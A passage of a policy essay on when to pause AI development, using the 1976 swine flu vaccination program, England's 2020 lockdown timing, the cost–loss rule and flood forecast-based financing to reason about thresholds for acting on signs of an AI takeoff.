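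Finally, human-level AI might change society so much that no plan made beforehand would work. This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but the upheaval could also make drastic action easier. Dickens acknowledges that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger may create enough support for a pause to outweigh the financial incentives against it.

That anger may come too late. Companies could automate AI research before AI replaces most other workers, since most businesses adopt AI slowly. Public demand for a pause might then peak after the means to enforce one had weakened. Dickens's definition of human-level AI makes this more likely, because AI that could do most jobs could probably do most AI research too.

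His argument is therefore a fairly strong case against waiting for human-level AI, but a much weaker one for pausing immediately, because leverage could rise for another year and still fall below today's level by the time AI reaches human level. In the table, the chance is almost equal in the first and last rows and highest between them. A government waiting for the best moment would have trouble recognizing it, and would need to have done much of its preparation beforehand. Dickens adds that by the time campaigners have won political support and worked out the rules, AI may already have reached human level.

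## What did acting early on swine flu in 1976 and late on COVID-19 in 2020 cost?

Nobody has yet paused AI development on a false alarm or responded too late to a takeoff, so the harm from either mistake is unknown. Public health has examples of acting too early and too late. In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never came. In March 2020, the British government ordered its first lockdown when COVID-19 was already spreading fast.

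### From Fort Dix to a national program

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began coming down with respiratory infections. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu, which doctors had rarely seen spread between people since the 1920s. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

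Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the next health secretary, estimated that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. David Sencer, the CDC's director at the time, and Donald Millar, who ran its vaccination program, put the number at over 200 in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Even the lower estimate meant that the virus could spread from person to person. But nobody found a case outside the camp, in the United States or abroad, without a link to pigs.

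The CDC's vaccine advisers met on March 10, 1976. Most seem to have put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, as they later told Neustadt and Fineberg, but nobody argued for a number at the meeting. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006), no one there thought the virus was as dangerous as the 1918 virus.

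The government had to decide quickly whether to make a vaccine. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for months. Sencer wrote a memo giving the government two weeks to decide. He called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and asked the government to commit, in a single decision, to making enough vaccine for everyone and injecting it before winter.

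The stated danger grew as the warning moved up through the government. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was unknown. Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was enough to justify acting. That same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He later said that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

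On March 24, President Gerald Ford asked a roomful of scientists whether to go ahead, and they all raised their hands. One of them later regretted not saying that the government should wait until it was sure of the threat. Ford announced the program that afternoon, flanked by Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines. Congress provided $135 million.

The program then stalled over who would pay if the vaccine hurt people. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who left about 100 million doses unbottled in vats. Congress felt little urgency until early August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of a mysterious respiratory disease. Swine flu was a suspected cause for a few days, until laboratory tests ruled it out. A week later, Congress still passed a law that made the federal government the defendant in any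 claim.

Clinics gave the first injections on October 1. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after vaccination, and nine states suspended the program. The deaths turned out to be coincidences, which are bound to happen when millions of old people get an injection, and the states soon restarted it. In late November, a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed from other states. On December 16, with no sign of a pandemic, the government suspended the program, and mass vaccination never resumed.

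### What the false alarm cost

About 45 million people had received the vaccine by then, according to Sencer and Millar. That fall, only one known case of swine flu in the country had no direct link to pigs.

Early data suggested that the vaccine gave Guillain–Barré syndrome to about one person in 105,000 and killed one in two million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which is nearly the same rate. At those rates, vaccinating 45 million people would have caused about 450 extra cases and a little over 20 deaths. About a fifth of patients still cannot walk after six months, so that was probably true of around 90 of these people.

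The program cost less than its budget, at least at first. By September 1978, the health department had committed $103 million and paid out $81 million, according to the General Accounting Office (1979), which audits federal spending for Congress. States and cities had spent perhaps $24 million more. People had also filed more than 3,300 claims against the government, totaling $3.2 billion. By December 1978, the government had paid 11 claims, for about $36,600, but nearly 3,000 were still pending.

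The program also did harm that is harder to add up. It took money and staff from other public health work, including school immunization and the control of venereal disease. The suspension also made the season's ordinary flu vaccine unavailable, because manufacturers had mixed it with the swine flu vaccine in the doses meant for people at high risk. Ordinary flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in late January, and the new health secretary had to decide within days whether to release those doses. He released them, and he also replaced Sencer. A year later, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a modest flu program because it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu", a small sign of the cry-wolf effect.

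The 1976 vaccination program also had some lasting benefits. It reached twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign, and it built the monitoring system that detected the Guillain–Barré cases. Earlier flu vaccines may have carried a similar risk that nobody noticed because too few recipients were closely monitored.

### Did making the vaccine have to mean giving it?

Neustadt and Fineberg criticize Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. The egg supply set a deadline for making the vaccine, but the government didn't have to decide in March whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a CDC adviser, had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but he never got an answer. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred a rule that everyone could understand, such as starting injections only after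 a second outbreak of a certain size.

They also object to the refusal to put a number on the risk of a pandemic. On July 19, after five months without a new outbreak, Ford asked his top health official, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but Cooper had no earlier estimate to lower. If he had said 10% in March, he would have had to give a lower number in July.

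Numbers would also have kept the chance of a pandemic apart from the chance of a severe one. Suppose an adviser gave a 2% chance to each, so that another 1918 had a probability of

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or one in 2,500. Multiplied by the million deaths that Mathews feared, this gives an expected loss of 400 lives. An adviser who put both chances at 20% would get one in 25 and an expected loss of 40,000 lives. Mathews's letter treated both as certain. Still, even 400 lives would be a good reason to spend $135 million on a vaccine that officials believed was safe, if the program could have saved most of them.

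Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the decision with the same four boxes that describe the choice about an AI pause. He counted only public health, so a needless program was no loss, and the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a program. Under those assumptions, acting is always the right choice, however unlikely the danger.

Sencer and Millar reply that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. Officials feared that if they waited for the virus to appear elsewhere, it would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and by then air travelers could have carried the flu across the country. A quiet spring did not prove that people were safe, since the first outbreak in 1918 came in April but the disease did not become widespread until late summer. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne (2006)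 also stood by his advice to vaccinate at once rather than stockpile.

The program's results partly support this fear. In the busiest week that Neustadt and Fineberg report, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that pace, it would take 31 weeks to reach 200 million. Leading skeptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have done the job within two months if swine flu had returned, which would require almost four times the pace. Frightened people would have come forward sooner than people who doubted the threat, but relying on that large an increase would have been risky.

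The Guillain–Barré cases are a better argument for storing the vaccine. Sencer and Millar point out that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's benefit would have far exceeded this small risk. But it wasn't spreading, and stored vaccine would not have paralyzed anyone. They defend the program as a whole but write that the decision to start injections because of Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate".

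Making the vaccine in March therefore looks sensible, but injecting it in October, after nearly eight months without another outbreak, is much harder to defend. Even with the March start, the program would have been too late for a pandemic that September. Ahart (1977), in *The Swine Flu Program*, told Congress that the vaccine available when injections began could have covered only about 12% of the population, mainly because of the liability dispute.

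### What a week cost England in 2020

England's first COVID-19 death occurred on March 5, 2020. A week later, the government told people with a fever or a persistent dry cough to isolate themselves, and on March 23 it ordered a full national lockdown.

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated what would have happened if the lockdown had started earlier or later. They built a model in which people catch the virus, become infectious, and then recover or die, and they modelled age groups, hospitals and care homes separately. For each of seven regions, they adjusted the model until it matched the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood samples. They then reran it with different lockdown dates.

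| Start of the first lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by July 1, 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| March 23, as it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

An earlier start would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, while another week's delay would have caused about 84,000 more. The second figure is so much larger because infections were multiplying, so each week added more cases than the last.

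The date the lockdown ended mattered much less. Lifting it two weeks earlier would have caused about 9,400 more deaths by December, though the interval runs from 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more. Lifting it two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300. Infections were low by then, so two weeks of extra contact would have spread the virus less.

In models of other countries, a few days also made a large difference. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model of Germany by Dehning and colleagues in which moving social distancing by five days changed the total number of cases at least threefold. In a model by Yang and colleagues, the epidemic reached about 352,000 cases by the end of April if control measures came five days late, and 41,000 if they came five days early.

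The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion about England. Its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* estimates that locking down one week earlier could have prevented 48% of first-wave deaths, or about 23,000. The inquiry accepts that the government had no choice but to lock down by March 23, but blames governments for letting a lockdown become unavoidable. Its chair, Heather Hallett, called the four UK governments' response "too little, too late" in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

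### Doubts about the 23,000

Nobody can observe the epidemic that an earlier lockdown would have produced. In an opinion piece, UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry ignored peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality, and that the inquiry's conclusion seemed predetermined. Knock and colleagues published a scientific study of that question, but its results depend on their model's assumptions.

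One of these is about what people do without orders. In the model, the trend in transmission can change only on the dates of major policy changes. If people began avoiding one another out of fear, the model's estimate of the policies' effect would include at least some of the resulting drop in transmission. People might also have been less willing to obey an order a week earlier, when fewer had died. The earlier lockdown could therefore have saved fewer than 23,000 lives. The estimate for a later lockdown is probably too high, because many people would have stayed home on their own as hospitals filled up.

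The 23,000 figure also covers only the first wave. By December 2020, the virus had infected 8% to 22% of people, depending on the region, so most could still catch it. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller first wave might have led to a larger second one, unless the government also moved its autumn measures forward. But delaying an infection was still useful. The share of infected people who died fell from about 1% to 0.8% during the first wave, partly because doctors got better at treating COVID-19, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December.

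The study leaves out the harms of lockdown, such as lost income, missed schooling and untreated illness. An earlier lockdown would not necessarily have lasted longer, because infections would have peaked at a lower level and might have fallen far enough to reopen sooner. But if it had lasted one week longer and that week had cost £10 billion, each death avoided would have cost about £435,000. Many of the victims were very old, and more than a quarter of deaths occurred in care homes, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this was worth paying. If half of the people saved would have died in the second wave instead, the cost per death avoided would double.

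According to Kapoor (2025), the inquiry also concluded that Britain could have avoided lockdowns altogether if lighter restrictions had come sooner. Knock and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because they found that only national lockdowns consistently made infections fall, while limits on gatherings and local restrictions that autumn did not. Lighter restrictions might have worked better in February, when there were far fewer cases, but that is more speculative than the claim that a week's delay led to thousands of deaths.

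### A bad outcome does not prove a bad decision

In deaths, the belated response looks about a thousand times worse than the false alarm.

| | Swine flu, United States, 1976 | COVID-19, England, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Vaccinating against a pandemic that did not come | Locking down about a week late |
| Deaths from the mistake | A little over 20 | About 23,000 |
| Basis of that number | Reported illness after vaccination | A model of what would have happened otherwise |
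| Chance to correct it | Officials stopped the injections in a day | None, once people had caught the virus |

But we can't tell how much harm such mistakes usually do from two cases chosen because they went wrong. The 1976 program was also an unusually cheap precaution. If Ford had locked down the country for months over the outbreak at Fort Dix, the false alarm would have cost far more. Given the sums invested in AI, a pause in AI development might be closer in cost to a lockdown than to a vaccination campaign.

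A decision is good if it was sensible given what people knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. In the road-salting experiment, following the best advice meant salting on many nights that stayed mild, and officials may likewise be right to prepare for ten threats like Fort Dix even if nine come to nothing. A lucky result also doesn't prove that a decision was good. If swine flu had arrived in November 1976, Ford might have become a hero, but leaving Alexander's question unanswered would still have been a mistake.

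By this standard, the strongest criticism of the 1976 program concerns the summer and fall. Every week without a case made a pandemic less likely, and officials had no way to act on this information. Waiting to vaccinate would have given up some protection, but the vaccine would still have been in storage.

In March 2020, the British government learned much less by waiting, and the delay did much more harm. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* argues that when an epidemic grows as quickly as COVID-19 did at first, there is effectively no time to learn about the disease before a decision is needed. Officials did not know exactly how deadly the virus was or how long people would put up with restrictions. But one more week was unlikely to settle those questions, and Knock and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled the number of deaths.

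The two cases therefore don't support a general rule of acting early or of waiting. They suggest comparing what could be learned by waiting with the harm that waiting would do, which is the idea behind option value. They also show why it helps to choose in advance what evidence would change the plan. For AI, preparing inspectors and legal powers would be roughly like making the vaccine, and ordering a pause would be like injecting it.

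### Where the comparison with AI fails

Scientists understand fairly well how epidemics grow. Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person in England passed the virus to 2.8 others on average when nobody was yet immune. Infections keep multiplying as long as that number stays above one, so officials in March 2020 could project the next few weeks with some confidence. Nobody has a similar rule for AI research, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speedup does not imply that progress must continue at any particular rate.

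Past epidemics also make it possible to estimate how often they happen. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* lists three flu pandemics in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. So short a list misled even an expert. Kilbourne counted 1946 as well, noticed that the pandemics from then on were exactly 11 years apart, and warned in February 1976 that the next one was coming soon. It arrived in 2009. Forecasters of an AI takeoff don't have even three past cases to work from.

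Competition weakens the comparison between epidemics and AI. When one country locks down, its neighbors may win some of its trade, but they gain little else from its loss. They may also benefit because fewer infected travelers cross the border. A government that fears losing its lead in AI has a reason to wait for others to act first, and a government facing an epidemic largely lacks that reason.

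During an epidemic, frightened people stay home, which partly makes up for a slow government. Signs of an AI takeoff could instead make competing AI companies hurry, in which case early government action would matter more than it does in an epidemic.

A lockdown also has a clearer purpose than a pause in AI development. In 2020, governments could hope to hold infections down until a vaccine was ready, and scientists already knew how to test one. AI safety researchers do not know how much time they would need, so a pause could end with the problem still unsolved.

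A late response to an epidemic can still work. In Knock and colleagues' model, a lockdown on March 30 would also have stopped the first wave, though many more people would have died. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, no later response could work. The 23,000 deaths are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a late response to AI could do.

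## How probable must a takeoff be before a pause is worth its cost?

A pause can make sense even if nobody is sure a takeoff is coming, just as it makes sense to insure a house against a fire nobody expects. How probable the takeoff must be depends on what the pause costs and how much harm it would prevent. Meteorologists worked out a simple version of this rule about a century ago.

### The cost–loss rule

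Suppose a protective measure costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*. Someone who takes the measure pays *C* whatever the weather does. Someone who doesn't take it loses *L* if the bad weather comes. If that happens with probability *p*, their average loss is *pL*. Protection is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost–loss ratio. In LeClerc's road-salting game, it was 20%.

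Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to 1922 and lists ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions. The ratio was about 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 1% to 12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

People with different ratios should respond differently to the same forecast. Richardson found that plain yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead helped only users with ratios between about 20% and 60%. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1977 that reliable probabilities are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts whatever the user's ratio. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, credits the decision model to Murphy and to earlier work by Thompson in 1952. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies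 the same decision model to six-hour forecasts of extreme rain.

An official estimate of the probability that a takeoff is under way would be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, because people who disagree about the cost of a pause need different amounts of evidence before they support one.

### When protection is only partial

The weather model assumes that protection always works and that the bad event always does damage. A pause might fail to prevent a catastrophe, and a takeoff might have gone well without one. Let *e* be the amount by which a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe if a takeoff is real. For someone whose credence in a takeoff is *p*, a pause prevents an average loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. The threshold credence, the lowest at which a pause is worth its cost, is therefore

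*p*\* = *C*/(*eL*)

The AI Futures Project gives illustrative risks of an AI takeover of 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict safety rules, which puts *e* at about 0.35. Under those rules, independent assessors would estimate the risk at each company, and the government would cap it. For three frontier companies, the group puts the average risk at roughly 1% per company per month. At exactly 1%, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months.

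These rules differ from a pause, which the group treats as a stopgap until regulators can put better rules in place. Using 0.35 for a pause therefore assumes that people would use the time to achieve about as much as these rules would. The table sets the cost of a pause at 1 and also shows the results if a pause achieves less.

| Cost of a catastrophe (pause = 1) | *e* = 0.35 | *e* = 0.175 | *e* = 0.08 |
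|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 29% | 57% | Never worthwhile |
| 3 | 95% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

"Never worthwhile" means that the threshold is above 100%, so even someone certain of a takeoff should not pay for the pause.

A person can reach the 3% threshold without caring about distant generations. By the life-expectancy estimate based on Bostrom's figures, a year's delay harms existing people about as much as a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe. That makes a catastrophe about 130 times as bad as the delay, which puts the threshold at about 2%. Using Bostrom's own higher death rate raises the threshold to 7%.

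The 29% threshold fits someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that a pause will never end and thinks a permanent ban would be as bad as a catastrophe. On those assumptions, the expected harm from a pause is at least a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. The 95% threshold fits someone who puts the chance of a permanent ban at one in three. It also fits someone who expects a takeoff to cause serious damage that society could repair, such as a cyberattack three times as harmful as the pause.

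People can also disagree about *e*. Someone who thinks a national pause would let a careless rival take the lead might set it at zero or below. For that person, even certainty that a takeoff was under way would not justify the pause.

### How far should a sign move credence?

A sign of takeoff should raise credence only if it is more likely to appear during a takeoff than without one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

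odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the chance of seeing the sign if a takeoff is under way, and the false alarm rate is the chance of seeing it if none is. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the hit rate is twice the false alarm rate, seeing the sign raises the odds to 2 to 9, or a credence of 18%.

The next table starts from 10% and compares a weak sign with a strong one. The chances are invented.

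| What people observe | Chance during a takeoff | Chance without a takeoff | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak sign appears | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| The weak sign does not appear | 20% | 60% | 4% |
| The strong sign appears | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| The strong sign does not appear | 20% | 90% | 2% |

Someone with a threshold of 3% would already favor a pause at a 10% probability of takeoff, and would change their mind only if the strong sign did not appear. Someone with a threshold of 29% would favor a pause only if the sign appeared. Nothing in the table would lead someone with a threshold of 95% to favor a pause.

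METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is probably stronger evidence of a takeoff than one of the two signs and weaker than the other. A speedup alone is fairly likely without a takeoff, as the one in 2024 showed. METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent speedup strengthens the evidence, but the gains could still stall later.

Two weak signs would raise a credence from 10% to 31%, enough to cross the 29% threshold, if they were independent. But Anthropic's automation share, code output and staff survey all come from one company and partly measure the same thing, so someone who treats them as three separate pieces of evidence will become too confident.

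Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. The strong sign appears in only 10% of cases without a takeoff, but those cases are nine times as common as cases with one, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The tornado studies used "false alarm rate" differently, to mean the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong.

### What forecasters currently believe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. None of the results discussed here directly gives the probability that a takeoff is under way, but one from the launch of its survey panel in 2025 comes closest. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can match or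 surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

The institute first reported the 23% as an ordinary probability, then changed the wording after the reader objected. A panelist who expects 23% of colleagues to choose a scenario doesn't necessarily think it has a 23% chance of happening. The scenario also describes what AI can do, without specifying whether AI's own research produced those capabilities. So the 23% is a rough substitute for an estimated probability of takeoff.

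Experts' longer forecasts suggest even less urgency. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance of that happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

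These experts have repeatedly underestimated AI. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best model would score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though one reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems. In the spring survey, experts expected models to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already 3.1 hours before the survey ended. These misses are a good reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but doing well on tests doesn't prove that AI research will accelerate itself.

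Members of the AI Futures Project are much more confident, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. But even among them, some think aggressive slowing would clearly be good today, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. The group attributes this disagreement partly to members' different forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone, with median dates ranging from 2027 to 2030. They are all confident that aggressive slowing would be good at about that milestone.

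Experts also see much less danger. In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid by 2030 and 2% if it is slow. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimates were 1% and 0.08%.

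If a pause could turn the rapid world into the slow one, these answers would make *e* about 0.08, less than a quarter of the value from the AI Futures Project's example. This figure may be slightly too low, because it leaves out cases where AI permanently takes power without killing a tenth of humanity. But a one-year pause would probably not make a rapid world as safe as a slow one, so 0.08 may still be too high.

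Anyone who can't put a number on *L* can turn the rule around and ask how much worse than a pause a catastrophe would have to be. With a credence of 23% and *e* at 0.08, the answer is

1/(0.23 × 0.08) ≈ 54

A tenth of the world's population is about 830 million people, so a pause would be worthwhile if it did less harm than 15 million deaths. If it achieved only a tenth of the reduction, the limit would be 1.5 million deaths. A short pause over a false alarm would probably do less harm than that, but a pause that never ended could do far more. With a credence of 50% and *e* at 0.35, a catastrophe would need to be only about six times as bad as a pause to justify pausing.

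Someone with the median expert's fairly low estimate of the danger could still support a short pause, but only if they believed that it would reduce the danger and that it would end.

### Acting on flood forecasts

Aid agencies face a similar choice when they hear a flood is likely. They used to send nearly all their help afterward, but some now release money when a forecast passes an agreed threshold. In *Forecast-based financing* (2015), Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues adapted the cost–loss rule for this purpose, adding a cost for acting in vain, since workers may have to return supplies to a warehouse and people may trust the next warning less.

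Officials can be reluctant to act on warnings that are often wrong. In the areas of England and Wales studied, only nine of 36 heavy-rain advisories came before a flood. Emergency responders said that if fewer than 70% of alerts were correct, they could only raise awareness. That threshold is much higher than the cost–loss ratios for orchards or icy roads. One reason may be that officials get blamed for acting when no flood follows.

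The Uganda Red Cross had to choose a threshold for acting on flood forecasts. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes workshops where disaster managers discussed the consequences of acting before a flood, missing one and acting in vain. For handing out water purification supplies, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground, the managers agreed they could accept acting in vain about half the time. They dropped evacuation from the plan, because about a quarter of them would not accept evacuating people in vain even once.

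The researchers then compared about six years of forecasts with readings from the only river gauge in the area. They estimated that if the Red Cross acted whenever the forecast chance of a flood reached 50%, there was a 19% chance that it would act in vain more often than the managers could accept. This chance rose only to 24% with a 30% trigger and fell only to 18% with a 70% trigger. The researchers could not tell which trigger was best because there were so few floods on record.

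In Bangladesh in July 2020, the United Nations began preparing when forecasters saw more than a 50% chance of extreme flooding within ten days. It released the money when a five-day forecast met a second trigger. The World Food Programme sent cash worth about two weeks of food to 23,434 poor households, and more than half received it three days before the forecast peak. After the previous year's flood, similar aid had arrived 100 days late.

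*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared these households with others on the same aid lists that missed out because they lacked a working account with one mobile-payment company. Households that got the cash were more likely to move people and animals out of danger, and they were later 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without eating. Three months later, they still reported being more satisfied with their lives. This wasn't a randomized trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

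The flood was one of the worst in decades, so the study shows the benefit of acting early on a true alarm. If the alarm had been false, the families would still have had money for food, and the agency would have lost only the chance to use it elsewhere. A pause in AI development is more like an evacuation, which is expensive and disruptive even if the danger never comes. The Dutch evacuated about 200,000 people in 1995, and the dikes held. The evacuation could still have been right by the cost–loss rule, but the Ugandan managers' refusal suggests how hard such a decision is to defend.

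### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a pause and *e* is 0.35, the threshold falls to about one in 350,000. Counting everyone who might ever live could make *L* larger still, and then almost any rumor would justify a pause. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger talks someone out of their wallet by promising an unimaginably large reward.

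Part of the answer is that a pause might also cause an enormous loss. It might become permanent, for example, or put a reckless developer in charge. If the chance of a loss as large as *L* from the pause itself is *q*, the threshold becomes

*p*\* = *C*/(*eL*) + *q*/*e*

As *L* grows, the first part shrinks toward zero but the second part stays the same. With *e* at 0.35, the threshold never falls below 2.9% if *q* is 1%, or below 29% if *q* is 10%, however bad the catastrophe would be. The severity of a possible catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a pause on a mere rumor, although *q* is at least as hard to estimate as the chance of a takeoff.

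A more basic doubt is whether to use averages at all. Richardson notes that the weather model assumes a user who cares only about average expense over the long run. A road manager makes the same decision every winter night, so the wasted salt and prevented accidents average out. A government may face only one takeoff, and after a permanent catastrophe there would be no later decisions to average over. Some people respond by ignoring very small probabilities, which raises the threshold. Others accept a higher average expense to avoid the worst outcome, as people do when they buy insurance, and this lowers the threshold.

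None of this matters much at the probabilities forecasters report, such as 10% or 23%. The objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who would halt AI development over a one-in-a-million chance, but most of the current disagreement is about much larger probabilities.

### What if the inputs are guesses?

Errors in the formula's inputs compound. Suppose the best guesses for *C*, *e* and *L* give a threshold of 10%, but each could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If all three errors push the threshold the same way, the true value could be as low as 0.4%, or so high that no credence would justify a pause. With a range this wide, someone who already wants a particular answer can easily find inputs that produce it.

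Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2015) recommend changing each estimate to see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same across every plausible value, the guesses are good enough. For AI, the guesses usually aren't good enough, since the thresholds in the first table start at 3% and in some cases no probability is high enough to justify a pause. Forecasters also have no past takeoffs to check their probabilities against, so some people prefer decision rules that don't need probabilities.

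But the formula is still useful for finding out what people disagree about. One person needed a catastrophe to be 54 times as bad as a pause, and the other needed it to be six times as bad. Their credences differed by a factor of about two, but their values of *e* differed by a factor of more than four. So they would learn more from studying how dangerous a takeoff would be, and whether a pause would help, than from arguing about whether a takeoff has begun.

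### When the alarms keep coming

A government with a low threshold will pause needlessly many times. If *e* is 0.35 and a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a pause, the break-even probability of takeoff is one in 35. If the government paused for 35 alarms of that strength, about 34 of the pauses would be needless. Together, the pauses would do 35 times the harm of a single pause, and the one made before a real takeoff would prevent an equal loss on average, but no government would survive 34 needless pauses.

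Each further pause would probably also cost more than the last, because the lead over rivals shrinks and opposition hardens. Suppose each needless pause doubled the cost of the next. The probability of takeoff needed to justify a pause would then rise from 3% at the first alarm to 6%, 11%, 23%, 46% and, at the sixth, 91%. The cost of the first pause should therefore include the possible harm to later decisions.

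The risk of ignoring alarms also accumulates. If ten independent alarms each have a 3% chance of being real, someone who dismisses them all has a 26% chance of dismissing at least one real takeoff.

The Uganda plan barred the Red Cross from repeating a measure while the last one still offered protection. Trenches, for example, last about 90 days, so a second flood forecast within that time would not trigger funding for new ones. A pause offers much less lasting protection, unless people use it to improve security or build up inspections. Governments can at least learn from false alarms. If the same sign has appeared three times without a takeoff, its false alarm rate is probably higher than people thought, and its fourth appearance should raise their credence in a takeoff by less.

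## When is it worth waiting for clearer evidence?

The cost–loss rule covers only two options, pausing now or never pausing. A government can also wait a few months, look at the evidence again and then decide. Waiting might spare it a needless pause. But if the takeoff is real, a later pause will probably achieve less, because automated research makes a pause harder to enforce.

### The value of keeping a choice open

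Economists first studied this problem in decisions about developing wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, pointed out that people who leave a valley alone can still develop it later, but may never be able to restore it once they do. If they could soon learn what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. This is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

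Suppose a dam would earn $10 million but flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or $18 million. Building now gains $1 million on average. Waiting to learn the valley's worth, and building only if it is worth nothing, gains $5 million on average, minus the cost of the delay.

People can resume AI development after a pause but cannot reverse a catastrophe, which seems to favor pausing. But a pause also causes permanent losses, such as part of a lead over rivals or the lives of people who die before a delayed cure arrives. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, made the same point about pollution, where lasting damage is a reason to act early and unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait. He cites Charles Kolstad's result that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if prevention involves no unrecoverable costs, but can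 favor polluting either more or less if some of the cost is unrecoverable.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example where acting now and waiting are almost equally good. A policy costs $2 billion and prevents pollution that would do an expected $2.5 billion of harm, so it passes an ordinary cost–benefit test. But in ten years, the government will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting to find out is better than acting now by $87 million. If the pollution fades half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by canceling it.

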